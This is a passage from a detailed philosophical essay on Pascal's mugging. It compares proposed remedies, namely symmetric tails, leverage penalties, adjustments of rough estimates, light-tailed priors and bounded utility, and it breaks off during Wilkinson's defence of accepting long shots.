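A bet with symmetric tails gives Pascal no consistent reason to pay, because every large gain from handing over the wallet is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size, and raising the stakes increases both equally. In bet A only the gains are large, so raising the prize always makes the bet more attractive.

An adjustment based only on the mean and variance cannot account for this. In an example from the online debate, Warren Buffett offers to play a hand of poker, paying $1 billion if he loses and charging nothing if he wins. Asking him to play for $100 instead would be absurd, but someone who scores each game by its mean payoff minus one hundred-millionth of its variance, measured in dollars, would do so. With an even chance of winning, the $100 game scores about 50 and the billion-dollar game scores minus 2 billion.

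The same worry applies to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for adjusting rough estimates of an action's benefits, which assumes that the error in an estimate follows a bell curve. Because a bell curve is symmetric, a very rough estimate of a large benefit implies a substantial chance of much less benefit, or even of harm. Buffett's offer carries no matching chance of a loss. One reply is that a billion-dollar offer is more likely to be a hoax, so Pascal might expect less from it than from a $100 offer. That may be true, but a hoaxer would not pay a smaller prize either if Pascal asked for one. The reply also concerns how far credence should fall as promises grow, and does not show that large variance is bad in itself.

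Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugger's offer only seems one-sided, because some other stranger might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to the remote rewards for paying and away from the equally remote rewards for refusing. Hiller and Hasan do not think Pascal should ignore small probabilities in general. If the mugger might knock him out at any moment, the chance of it happening at any particular instant is tiny, but stepping back lowers the total risk, and no comparable risk of stepping back offsets that benefit. They also argue that asking for a wallet is evidence against the mugger having magic powers, because someone with such powers would hardly need the money.

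They treat the mugging as a problem of skewness and try to solve it by restoring the balance. The argument about the wallet seems stronger than the claim of exact symmetry because it gives Pascal a reason to doubt this mugger, whereas the symmetry claim relies on his having no reason to favour either side.

### Where skewness falls short

The usual coefficient of skewness doesn't identify muggings reliably. For a single prize, it depends on the chance of winning, not the size of the prize. It did not change when Bostrom's mugger raised his offer from 10¹⁶ days to 10¹⁸, although only the higher offer was worth more than the wallet. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of winning 1 util has the same skewness as bet A, but nobody would give up a wallet for it. Ordinary lottery tickets are also highly skewed. A $2 ticket with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $100 million has a skewness of about 10,000, but an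 expected loss of $1.

A bet can even have almost no skewness and still be a mugging. Adding a 10⁻²² chance of losing 10²⁰ utils to bet A brings its skewness close to zero, because the cube of the loss, weighted by its probability, cancels the weighted cube of the prize. But the added loss reduces the mean by only 0.01 utils, so an expected utility maximiser still pays.

Penalising skewness would also have strange results. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed that people add to expected utility a measure of risk that depends on both the standard deviation and the skewness. His formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia gives it, uses a quantity that roughly equals the prize for a single long shot and minus the loss for a single remote loss. Suppose Pascal subtracts 10⁻¹⁵ times this quantity from the mean and ignores the standard deviation. Bet A then scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so he refuses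 it. But a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of losing 10¹⁸ utils scores −100 + 1,000 = 900, so he would give something up to take that risk. Allais did not propose this penalty, but it is the simplest way to use skewness against the mugger.

The skewness coefficient does not exist when variance is infinite, because its formula divides by an infinite quantity. One can still compare the weights of the two tails. Stable distributions, for example, have a parameter that measures asymmetry even when their variance is infinite. But symmetry does not guarantee that expected utility is defined, since the Cauchy distribution is symmetric and has no mean.

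### How decay and direction combine

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, all the promises are of gains, and only the rate at which credence falls changes. Pascal first puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000) and the chance of the mugger promising x days at 1/2^x, which makes the offer worth a few billionths of a day. The mugger then brings in his boss, who claims that whenever he would promise x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. The expected total becomes infinite and stays infinite even when Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect his doubts about the colleagues. It becomes tiny again only when he makes his credence fall exponentially with x. The mugger complains that Pascal chose this function just to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits it. Hiller and Hasan think he needs an independent reason, so they turn to symmetry.

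To see how decay and lopsidedness combine, suppose that paying the mugger gives Pascal a 0.03 × x^(−a) chance of gaining more than x utils and a 0.02 × x^(−a) chance of losing more than x, for every x of at least 1. The table shows his net expected gain when he counts only gains and losses up to the same size limit. His wallet is worth 1 util.

| Tail index a | Results up to 10⁶ | Results up to 10¹⁸ | Results up to 10¹⁰⁰ |
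|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 10 million | 10⁴⁸ |

The variance is infinite in every row, and gains are always 1.5 times as likely as losses of the same size. The rows differ only in their tail index, which determines whether larger promises can ever outweigh the loss of the wallet. Every figure would be zero if gains and losses were equally likely. If their chances were swapped, every figure would be negative and Pascal would have an equally strong reason to refuse.

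Tail decay is therefore the main cause, since it determines whether promises can grow faster than credence falls. Lopsidedness determines whether Pascal has reason to pay or to refuse. Variance is mostly a symptom, because the rare, enormous results that make a mugging possible usually make the variance large too. As Armstrong pointed out, a finite variance also helps determine how many bets someone must take before the average becomes reliable.

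Lopsidedness determines whether the expectation favors gains or losses only if at least one tail is light enough to contribute a finite amount. In the last two rows both tails are too heavy for that, so the expectation is undefined and the figures depend on cutting off both tails at the same distance. If the gains had a tail this heavy and the losses did not, the expected gain would be infinite regardless of how Pascal summed the outcomes.

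The tail index also affects how exact Hiller and Hasan's symmetry between gains and losses has to be. With an index of 1.5, the gains are worth only 0.09 utils even if Pascal ignores the losses, so he can keep his wallet without appealing to symmetry. With an index of 1/2, the symmetry has to be almost perfect. If gains are more likely than losses by just one part in a billion, the net gain exceeds the value of the wallet once he counts outcomes up to about 10²¹ utils.

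## Priors with lighter tails

If Pascal loses his wallet because his credence falls too slowly as the mugger's promises grow, he can keep it by adopting credences that fall faster. He can still maximise expected utility and value every happy day equally. But he needs a reason to adopt those credences other than that they let him refuse the mugger.

### Waiting for the promise

Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In another version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the second player wins by naming the larger number. Pascal goes first when he states odds of one in 10 quadrillion and lets the mugger choose the reward afterwards.

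Baumann thinks Pascal's credence should depend on the promise, so Pascal should hear the promise before stating odds. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point in logical terms. The mugger relies on the claim that for every probability there is a reward large enough to outweigh it. That doesn't help him if the probability depends on the reward, because raising the reward then lowers the probability.

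Bostrom's mugger got around this reply by claiming magical powers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a magician would use the same mechanism to supply any sum. Pascal mainly doubts that the magic exists, and if it does, 10¹⁸ happy days may be no harder to supply than ten. The earlier card-trick example doesn't refute this. As a commenter there points out, Pascal expects an easy card trick to succeed because people can do one without magic. He would have extremely low credence in a card trick done by real magic.

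Pascal could answer that magicians may have limits. If he divides his credence among magicians of different strengths, his credence in the promise will fall as the promise grows. But any credence he reserves for an unlimited magician sets a minimum. Suppose he gives magic of some kind a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and thinks one magician in a million has no limits. His credence in the promise then never falls below 10⁻²², and a promise of 10²³ days is worth at least 10 utils. Baumann is right that the credence should depend on the promise, but that doesn't determine how fast it should fall.

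### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a particular rate in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Few people can ever decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so Pascal should think it unlikely that he can. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty and supports it with a counting argument.

Suppose that at most 10 people can share responsibility for a decision, and that at most 10 such decisions can settle any one person's fate. At most 100 people then help decide each person's fate, so a world of N people contains at most 100N pairs of a decider and someone whose fate they help decide. A person who helps decide the fate of n others accounts for n of these pairs, so at most 100N/n people can be in that position. Someone who is equally likely to be anyone in this world therefore has at most a 100/n chance of being one of them.

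Before Pascal sees any evidence, a promise to save n people is worth at most n × 100/n = 100 lives, however large n is. His other doubts reduce this further. If he thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger's story about magic is true, the promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁴ lives.

The argument fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, who offers Pascal extra days of his own life, because everyone could live for 10¹⁸ days without deciding anyone else's fate. Yudkowsky suggests counting causes and effects instead of people. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, only a few days could include a decision that determines all the others, so today is very unlikely to be one of them. But this requires Pascal to reason as if he might find himself on any day of his life, which is harder to justify.

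*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises two other objections. One is that the counting argument fails if there are infinitely many people. Person 1 could decide the fates of the first million people, person 2 the fates of the second million, and so on. Everyone would then decide a million fates, though only one person would decide each fate. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite worlds and suspects that infinity may be the source of the problem.

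The other objection is that the penalty seems too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If trillions of future people will live with the effects of global warming, the prior probability that humanity can do anything about it would be around one in a trillion. But ordinary evidence can overcome this prior. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so 40 bits offset odds of a trillion to one. Yudkowsky works through a more extreme case, in which the 100 billion humans who have lived so far determine whether the reachable galaxies will support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. He puts the prior at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits to offset, and estimates that a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. Looking around a room on Earth could supply enough evidence, if few other beings have similar experiences.

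### Why 1/n is not quite enough

A credence that falls like 1/n has a tail index of exactly 1. Suppose the probability that a stranger can save at least n people is c/n. If he promises to save exactly n people or nobody, the promise is worth c lives whatever n is. If he promises to save as many as he can, up to n, it is worth more, because a weaker stranger would still save some. The promise is then worth

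c × (1 + ln n)

lives, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 42c when n is 10¹⁸. It grows slowly, but it has no upper limit, and the mugger can name very large numbers. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, and a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. If n is a googolplex, the promise is worth about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ × c lives.

The mugger can also divide up his offer, because under the 1/n rate a smaller promise is worth just as much as a larger one. An agent who values every promise at 10 cents would refuse to pay $20 for a reward but would pay a penny for each two-thousandth of it. Branwen mistakenly defends the 1/n rate by arguing that an agent who refused the first offer would also refuse the smaller ones. In a similar example from *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks for $5 to save 3^^^3 people, and his victim gives the offer a probability of exactly 1 in 3^^^3. The victim offers a penny to save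 one five-hundredth as many people, and still expects to save one life on average.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a penalty on complexity. Each possible world gets its weight under Solomonoff's prior, and everyone in the world gets an equal share of that weight. If one person in a world of n people decides everyone's fate, the chance of being that person is the world's weight divided by n. Multiplying this chance by the n lives at stake gives the world's weight. The weights of all the worlds add up to no more than 1, so the total over all worlds is finite.

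The counting argument already supports a prior with lighter tails. It caps the average number of fates each person decides at 100, and the share of people who decide n fates at 100/n. The infinite total comes from treating 100/n as the exact probability for every n at once, which would violate the cap on the average.

### Evidence that can never be enough

Yudkowsky's main worry in *Pascal's Muggle* is that the penalty makes some truths impossible to believe. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for $5. The victim refuses, reasoning that the chance of being able to help so many people is about one in a googolplex. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky, shows an image of himself at a keyboard, and offers to rearrange the planets.

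The refusal follows from the amount of evidence required. Overturning odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, but a century of experience at a million bits per second supplies only about 3 × 10¹⁵. The victim could always explain the evidence as a hallucination, because the chance that neurons rearranged themselves to produce it is far higher than one in a googolplex.

The objection also applies to claims that don't involve magic. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that match all the data on dark energy. A colleague calculates that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so their choices would affect a googolplex lives. The colleague therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

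Any other prior that caps the value of every promise has the same defect if utility is unbounded, because believing in a large enough good would take more evidence than anyone could receive.

The victim could act on the evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the victim's credence from 1/n to about a billion in n, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. The victim hands over the $5 while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Only the strength of the evidence matters, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky thinks this is better than refusing, but he finds the reasoning suspicious and too clever.

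Yudkowsky would prefer to admit that his prior was wrong. People with well-calibrated priors almost never see strong evidence for something they gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If they do, they should reconsider how they arrived at that number instead of just multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. If he saw the sky open, he would pay the mugger and listen carefully to whatever the mugger said about probability.

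In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger has a good reply. Suppose Pascal thinks he has a one in a trillion chance of seeing the sky open like this, and would give the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 1,000 if he saw it. The laws of probability then require him to give the story a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ now, before he sees it. That is high enough for the mugging to succeed without any evidence if the mugger promises 3^^^3 lives.

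Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent, and compares it to that of someone who has not noticed that a theorem follows from a set of axioms. Such a person might assign a probability of 50 per cent to the theorem, but 90 per cent to the theorem and a helpful lemma together. After seeing the lemma, they raise their credence in the theorem. The mugger's argument seems to have the same effect as the lemma. After hearing it, Pascal can restore coherence by raising his present credence in the mugger's claim or by deciding that he would not believe it even if the sky opened, but Yudkowsky wants to avoid both.

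Another LessWrong post, *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, rejects the claim that refusing to pay reveals a tiny credence. Its author would not pay, but thinks the chance that the mugger has the powers he claims is much higher than five in a googolplex, and admits that this looks like a contradiction. Someone who values lives equally and maximises expected utility could refuse at that credence only if they thought paying was no more likely to save the lives than refusing. Yudkowsky doubts that the probabilities would balance so exactly.

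### Adjusting a rough estimate

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered his adjustment for rough estimates as another remedy. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) illustrates it with BeerAdvocate, a website that rated each beer as if it had 10 extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With those added reviews, a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97 stars, and one with 100 gets 4.88.

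Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and someone supplies an estimate x whose error follows a bell curve with standard deviation e. The adjusted value is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate x with error e becomes x/(1 + e²). An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if its error is 1, but about 0.1 if its error is 10.

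For a mugging, Karnofsky assumes that the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2x, so he sets the error equal to x. The adjusted value is then

x/(1 + x²)

The expected value is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so larger claims are worth less. By contrast, someone who gives a claim of x a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless and a 0.01 per cent chance of being right values it at 0.0001x, which grows without limit as x increases. Karnofsky concludes that a discount can look very cautious and still be much too small.

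The result depends on how the error grows. If the error stayed at 1,000, a claim of 10¹⁸ would still be worth about 10¹², even with a bell-curve prior. The adjusted value shrinks only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. That may fit a charity's rough estimate, but a mugger can choose any number he likes, and nothing suggests that the true value is distributed around it in a bell curve.

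Karnofsky adds that his analysis also works for log-normal distributions, where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The formula does carry over, but it may no longer protect against very large claims. Suppose the natural logarithms of the prior and of the error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A claim of x then has an expected value of about 1.28√x, so a claim of 10¹⁸ has an expected value of over a billion.

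In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates in this way, but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugging. He noted that even health programmes do not quite fit a log-normal curve, because some do harm and others save almost as much money as they cost, or more. Karnofsky replied that such a curve was a more reasonable approximation for muggings than Ord thought, and that most of his argument did not depend on it.

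A power-law prior shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose gains and losses are equally likely, and an action's effect exceeds v in size with probability v^(−a) for every v ≥ 1. If the error is again as large as the claim, the adjusted values are approximately as follows.

| Prior | Claim of 1,000 | Claim of 1 million | Claim of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10⁻¹² |
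| Power law, index 3 | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Power law, index 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 |
| Power law, index 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Power law, index 1/2 | 22 | 670 | 670,000 |

An estimate this rough barely distinguishes a true value near 0 from one near x, so it leaves the prior almost unchanged. Values around x therefore add roughly x^(1−a) to the adjusted value, as they do to the mean of any power law. With an index above 2, the adjusted value shrinks like 1/x, as it does for the bell curve. Pascal can therefore get Karnofsky's result without a bell curve, provided the tail is lighter than the ones that cause the problem.

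### Is a light tail dogmatic?

A bell-curve prior can heavily discount even good evidence. Suppose careful measurements put the value of an action at 1,000, with an error of only 100. Karnofsky's formula reduces this to 0.1, while the power-law prior of index 3 gives about 960. Under the bell curve, an effect of 1,000 standard deviations is so unlikely that overcoming the prior takes about 720,000 bits of evidence. With a power law of index 1.1, whose tail is still light enough for a finite mean, it takes about 11 bits. The bell curve therefore makes rare large events far harder to believe in than is necessary to stop the mugger.

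Karnofsky bases his prior on life experience, but someone who has seen the results of 10,000 decisions has little direct evidence about the far tail, where results occur less than once in 10,000 decisions. This would hardly matter if they knew that the results followed a bell curve and were unsure only of its width, because the power-law tail that Weitzman's calculation would give their forecast would have an index of roughly 10,000.

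Uncertainty about the shape of the distribution matters much more. Suppose Pascal is almost sure that his prior should have a light tail, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a tail index of 1/2. A promise of n utils is then worth at least about √n/1,000,000, which exceeds the value of his wallet once n is above a trillion. To be safe from every promise, he has to give all such heavy tails zero probability, which makes the charge of dogmatism serious.

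Pascal can fairly reply that nobody has evidence for the heavy tail either. Every prior has to thin out eventually because its probabilities add up to 1, but no observation reaches far enough to show how fast. He might add that a preference for simple hypotheses also comes before the evidence, but people need some preference of that kind to learn from experience, and they don't need a bell curve. Hanson's counting argument gives Pascal a better defence because it explains why credence should fall at a particular rate. It also avoids Hiller and Hasan's complaint that Pascal chooses his probability function just to keep his money. But the counting argument assumes a finite world, and Pascal would have to be certain of that too.

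### Mistakes about tiny probabilities

So far Pascal has known his own credences exactly. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by asking what Pascal should do if he might get them wrong. A deal that is good at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can be bad at 10⁻¹⁹, and people are poor at judging probabilities this small. Pascal's friend Arnauld therefore advises him to choose a plan before he meets the next mugger.

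In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, so the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he estimates. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a reward that makes the deal seem worth 1.5 utils. If Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the deal is really worth about 0.75 utils. If his estimate is 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as much, so the deal is worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest to him and pay the ones who seem less honest.

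Pascal objects that if his judgement is worthless, he should ignore it and keep the average of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld agrees that this would be right in the simple model. But in real life Pascal's judgement of strangers is worth something, and he can also misjudge how much it is worth.

Russell then lets the errors range over many orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, Pascal's prior for the correct probability is a bell curve centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimate has an error of three. The estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but the overestimates add more to expected utility than the underestimates take away. Russell sees this as a reason to expect people to overvalue long shots.

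Russell says Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but the stated assumptions imply that Pascal should multiply it by about 2.6. A few high values raise the average of Pascal's prior to about 4 × 10⁻¹², so 10⁻¹² is a low estimate. Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by about 9 and multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 900,000. He still discounts high estimates and scales up low ones, as Russell describes.

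None of these corrections stops the mugger. In Russell's model, the correction depends on Pascal's probability estimate and not on the size of the reward, so the mugger can overcome any discount by offering more. Karnofsky's adjustment avoids this only because he assumes that the error grows with the size of the claim.

The corrections are more useful when nobody is choosing the reward to exploit the person deciding. Russell's example is a donor who can either pay for nets that protect children from fever or support a speculative project that might help far more people. If the donor estimates that the project is worth five times as much as the nets but should divide that estimate by 9, the nets are the better choice.

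## Bounded utility and the cost of refusing long shots

Correcting Pascal's credences does not help if the mugger can offset the correction by promising more. Pascal could instead change how much he values larger rewards. If each extra happy day adds less utility than the one before, even an enormous promise may add little. How well this works depends on how quickly the added utility shrinks.

### How curvature thins a tail

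Suppose that an option's value exceeds v with probability v^(−a), and that utility is value to the power b, where b is between 0 and 1. Utility exceeds x only if value exceeds x^(1/b), which has a probability of

(x^(1/b))^(−a) = x^(−a/b)

The tail index of utility is therefore a/b, and expected utility is finite only if b is less than a.

| Tail index of value | Index with square-root utility | Index with cube-root utility |
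|---|---|---|
| 1 (St Petersburg game) | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 (Aquila game) | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1/10 | 1/5 | 3/10 |
| 0 (Pascal's fixed credence) | 0 | 0 |

With square-root utility, the St Petersburg game has an expected utility of about 2.4, so a player who starts with nothing would value it as much as a sure 5.8 ducats. The same square root could not protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger because, as the last row of the table shows, raising value to a power cannot thin a tail with an index of 0.

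Wilkinson's Aquila game leaves decisions about the distant future without expected values. As a possible remedy, he suggests a utility function that flattens out in both directions, so that each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts less. If expected utility then exists, an agent can rank options again, so anyone who takes the Aquila game seriously would have a new reason to be sensitive to risk.

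His own example does not achieve this. He takes the square root of each gain or loss and states that the game then has an expected utility of 0. But the square root only raises the index from 1/2 to 1, the same as for the Cauchy distribution, so the expected gains and losses are both still infinite. A cube root would work because it raises the index to 3/2, and the expected utility is then 0 by symmetry.

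Cube-root utility has odd effects elsewhere. Suppose the value of everything else in the world adds up to zero. A sure gain of 1 million lives is then as good as an even chance of gaining 8 million, and a sure loss of 1 million is as bad as an even chance of losing 8 million. An agent with this utility function would therefore accept an even chance of losing 7 million lives to avoid a sure loss of 1 million.

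Wilkinson does not endorse the argument in the end. He notes that this attitude to risk would not come from the agent's own preferences, and that it may be a mistake to derive it from such complicated cases rather than simple ones where intuitions are clear. He also thinks there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality.

The cube root also fails to give a finite expected utility in some models of the future. If every history eventually ends in catastrophe, the tail index is roughly the risk of catastrophe divided by the rate of growth. With growth of 1 per cent and a risk of 0.1 per cent per million years, the index is 1/10, and only a power below 1/10 gives a finite expected utility. For someone who thinks the ratio could be arbitrarily close to zero, no positive power is low enough.

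### Why only a ceiling always works

Logarithmic utility grows more slowly than any positive power of value. If value follows a Pareto distribution with index a, its logarithm has a mean of 1/a, which is finite even for very heavy tails. But if Pascal is uncertain about the index and thinks a is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average of 1/a is infinite, and so is his expected utility.

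Chen and Wang pointed out that logarithmic utility also fails if the prizes in a St Petersburg game grow fast enough. Taking the logarithm twice would keep the expected utility finite for prizes of exp(exp(n)), but not for prizes of exp(exp(exp(n))). Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the general point to the mathematician Karl Menger, who made it in 1934. If utility has no upper limit, some prize has a utility of at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. A coin-tossing game with those prizes has infinite expected utility.

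If utility has both a floor and a ceiling, every option has a finite expected utility, because an average of numbers between two limits also lies between them. This is true for any tail, so Pascal does not need to know the tail index.

A ceiling limits what the mugger can extract but does not rule out paying him. Let c be the utility Pascal loses with his wallet, and let r be the room between his present utility and the ceiling. At a credence of p, even the largest promise is worth at most about p × r. A large enough promise therefore gets the wallet only if

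p > c/r

approximately. Take the earlier function in which n happy days have a utility of n/(n + 10,000), and Pascal has 10,000 days ahead of him. The wallet costs him 0.000025 and he has 0.5 of room, so the threshold is 1 in 20,000. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, he would give up no more than about two trillionths of his wallet. But if he thought the mugger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, a promise of about 1,050 extra days would be enough. That seems reasonable for an offer with such good odds.

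The height of the ceiling therefore matters, because if it left room for gains worth 10¹⁷ wallets, a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would be high enough for the mugging to succeed. To protect himself from threats, Pascal also needs a floor, like the one Nordhaus in effect proposed for near-zero consumption.

A ceiling on utility has one clear advantage over a prior with a light tail, since Pascal can keep an open mind about very large goods. If the sky opened and his credence in the mugger's story rose to 1 in 1,000, he could believe what he saw and pay. His prior would not have to be so low that no such evidence could persuade him.

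### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling on utility has a drawback, and that every other way of refusing long shots has a similar one. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

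If each trade cuts the chance of winning the prize by 1 per cent, about 3,700 trades take it from certainty to the mugger's odds of 10⁻¹⁶, and larger cuts get there in fewer trades. Each trade looks good on its own, because a tenfold increase in the prize seems well worth a 1 per cent cut in the odds. But together the trades exchange a sure good for almost certain death.

The general argument runs as follows. Start with any sure payoff. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Then there is a chain of options, each better than the last, that ends with a chance as small as we like. If betterness is transitive, the last option is better than the first. An agent must therefore accept at least one of three things:

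- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure payoff.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight cut in probability, there is some payoff for which no finite increase in the prize can make up for such a cut.
- Intransitivity: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

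Beckstead and Thomas largely set intransitivity aside, though they think their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in it. A person with intransitive preferences might accept every one of the devil's trades and then pay him to get the original ticket back.

An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Suppose Pascal starts with 10,000 sure days of life, and each trade multiplies the days by ten but cuts his chance of getting them by 1 per cent. If he doesn't get them, he dies at once. Because his utility function is bounded, he eventually refuses to trade, and the function determines when.

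| Trades made | Days promised | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 million | 0.9801 | 0.9704 |
| 3 | 10 million | 0.9703 | 0.9693 |

Pascal stops after the second trade. The devil cannot tempt him to make the third by offering more days, because a 0.9703 chance of any number of days has an expected utility below 0.9703.

An agent who is cautious in other ways still faces this choice. In risk-weighted utility theory, an agent may give a probability p a weight of p², so a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ counts as 10⁻³². The agent is still reckless if utility is unbounded, because a large enough prize makes up for the smaller weight.

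A reckless agent does not have to pay the mugger, however. Recklessness concerns a probability that stays fixed while the prize grows, as the devil's odds do at each step. If Pascal's credence in a promise of n utils falls like 1/n², he can keep his wallet however reckless he is. The trilemma is most pressing for someone who wants to refuse the mugger without relying on such credences.

### What timidity costs

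Some people may not mind turning down the devil's third trade, since a million happy days is a lot to risk. Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a case in which each step risks very little. A raffle has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is redesigned so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but in 1 per cent of wins it saves only 999. In the next version, a win usually saves 100,000 lives but in 1 per cent of cases saves 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives but in 1 per cent of cases saves nobody, so the raffle now has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives instead of a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000.

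A theory that is timid about this trade ranks the original raffle above the final one, so it implies that we should reject one of the changes along the way. Yet these changes seem harder to refuse than the devil's offers, because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing at most one life and a 99 in 1,000 chance of multiplying the lives saved by ten.

A ceiling on utility also produces extreme risk aversion at ordinary probabilities. In another of their examples, a gamble gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, but one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away, so the first gamble has higher expected utility.

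The most serious objection may be that the value of what we do here comes to depend on places that we cannot affect. Suppose a world with n billion happy lives has a utility of n/(n + 1), and a distant galaxy has an even chance of containing 10²¹ happy lives and is otherwise empty. We can choose between two projects here:

- One creates 10²¹ lives with a probability of half a trillionth, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty.
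- The other has an even chance of creating as many lives as we like, and succeeds only if the distant galaxy is full.

The second project can create a trillion times more lives with a probability a trillion times higher, but the first has the higher expected utility. When the galaxy is full, the world is already so close to the utility ceiling that no number of extra lives adds much. A defender of the ceiling could reply that the first project at least guards against an empty universe. That explains the ranking, but it is hard to accept that news from another galaxy should matter so much more than the size of the benefit and the chance of achieving it.

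Bounded utility can even encourage attention to long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally good but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. Suppose, with the same kind of utility function, that the world has 99 billion good lives if the records are accurate and the equivalent of 1 billion if the conspiracy is real. An extra good life then adds 2,500 times as much utility if the conspiracy is real. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, a benefit that arises only if the conspiracy is real is worth 2.5 times as much as an equal benefit that arises only if the records are accurate.

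A lower bound on utility is harder to defend than an upper bound. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. An agent near the lower bound would accept a serious risk of vastly more suffering in return for a slight chance of relief.

### The case for accepting long shots

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition,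 but he aims to show, without assuming expected value theory, that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

Wilkinson first questions the intuition against recklessness. People handle small probabilities badly even when the stakes are familiar. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, their intuitions about a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ deserve little trust. This weakens the objection to recklessness but is not a reason to be reckless, for which Wilkinson offers several other arguments.

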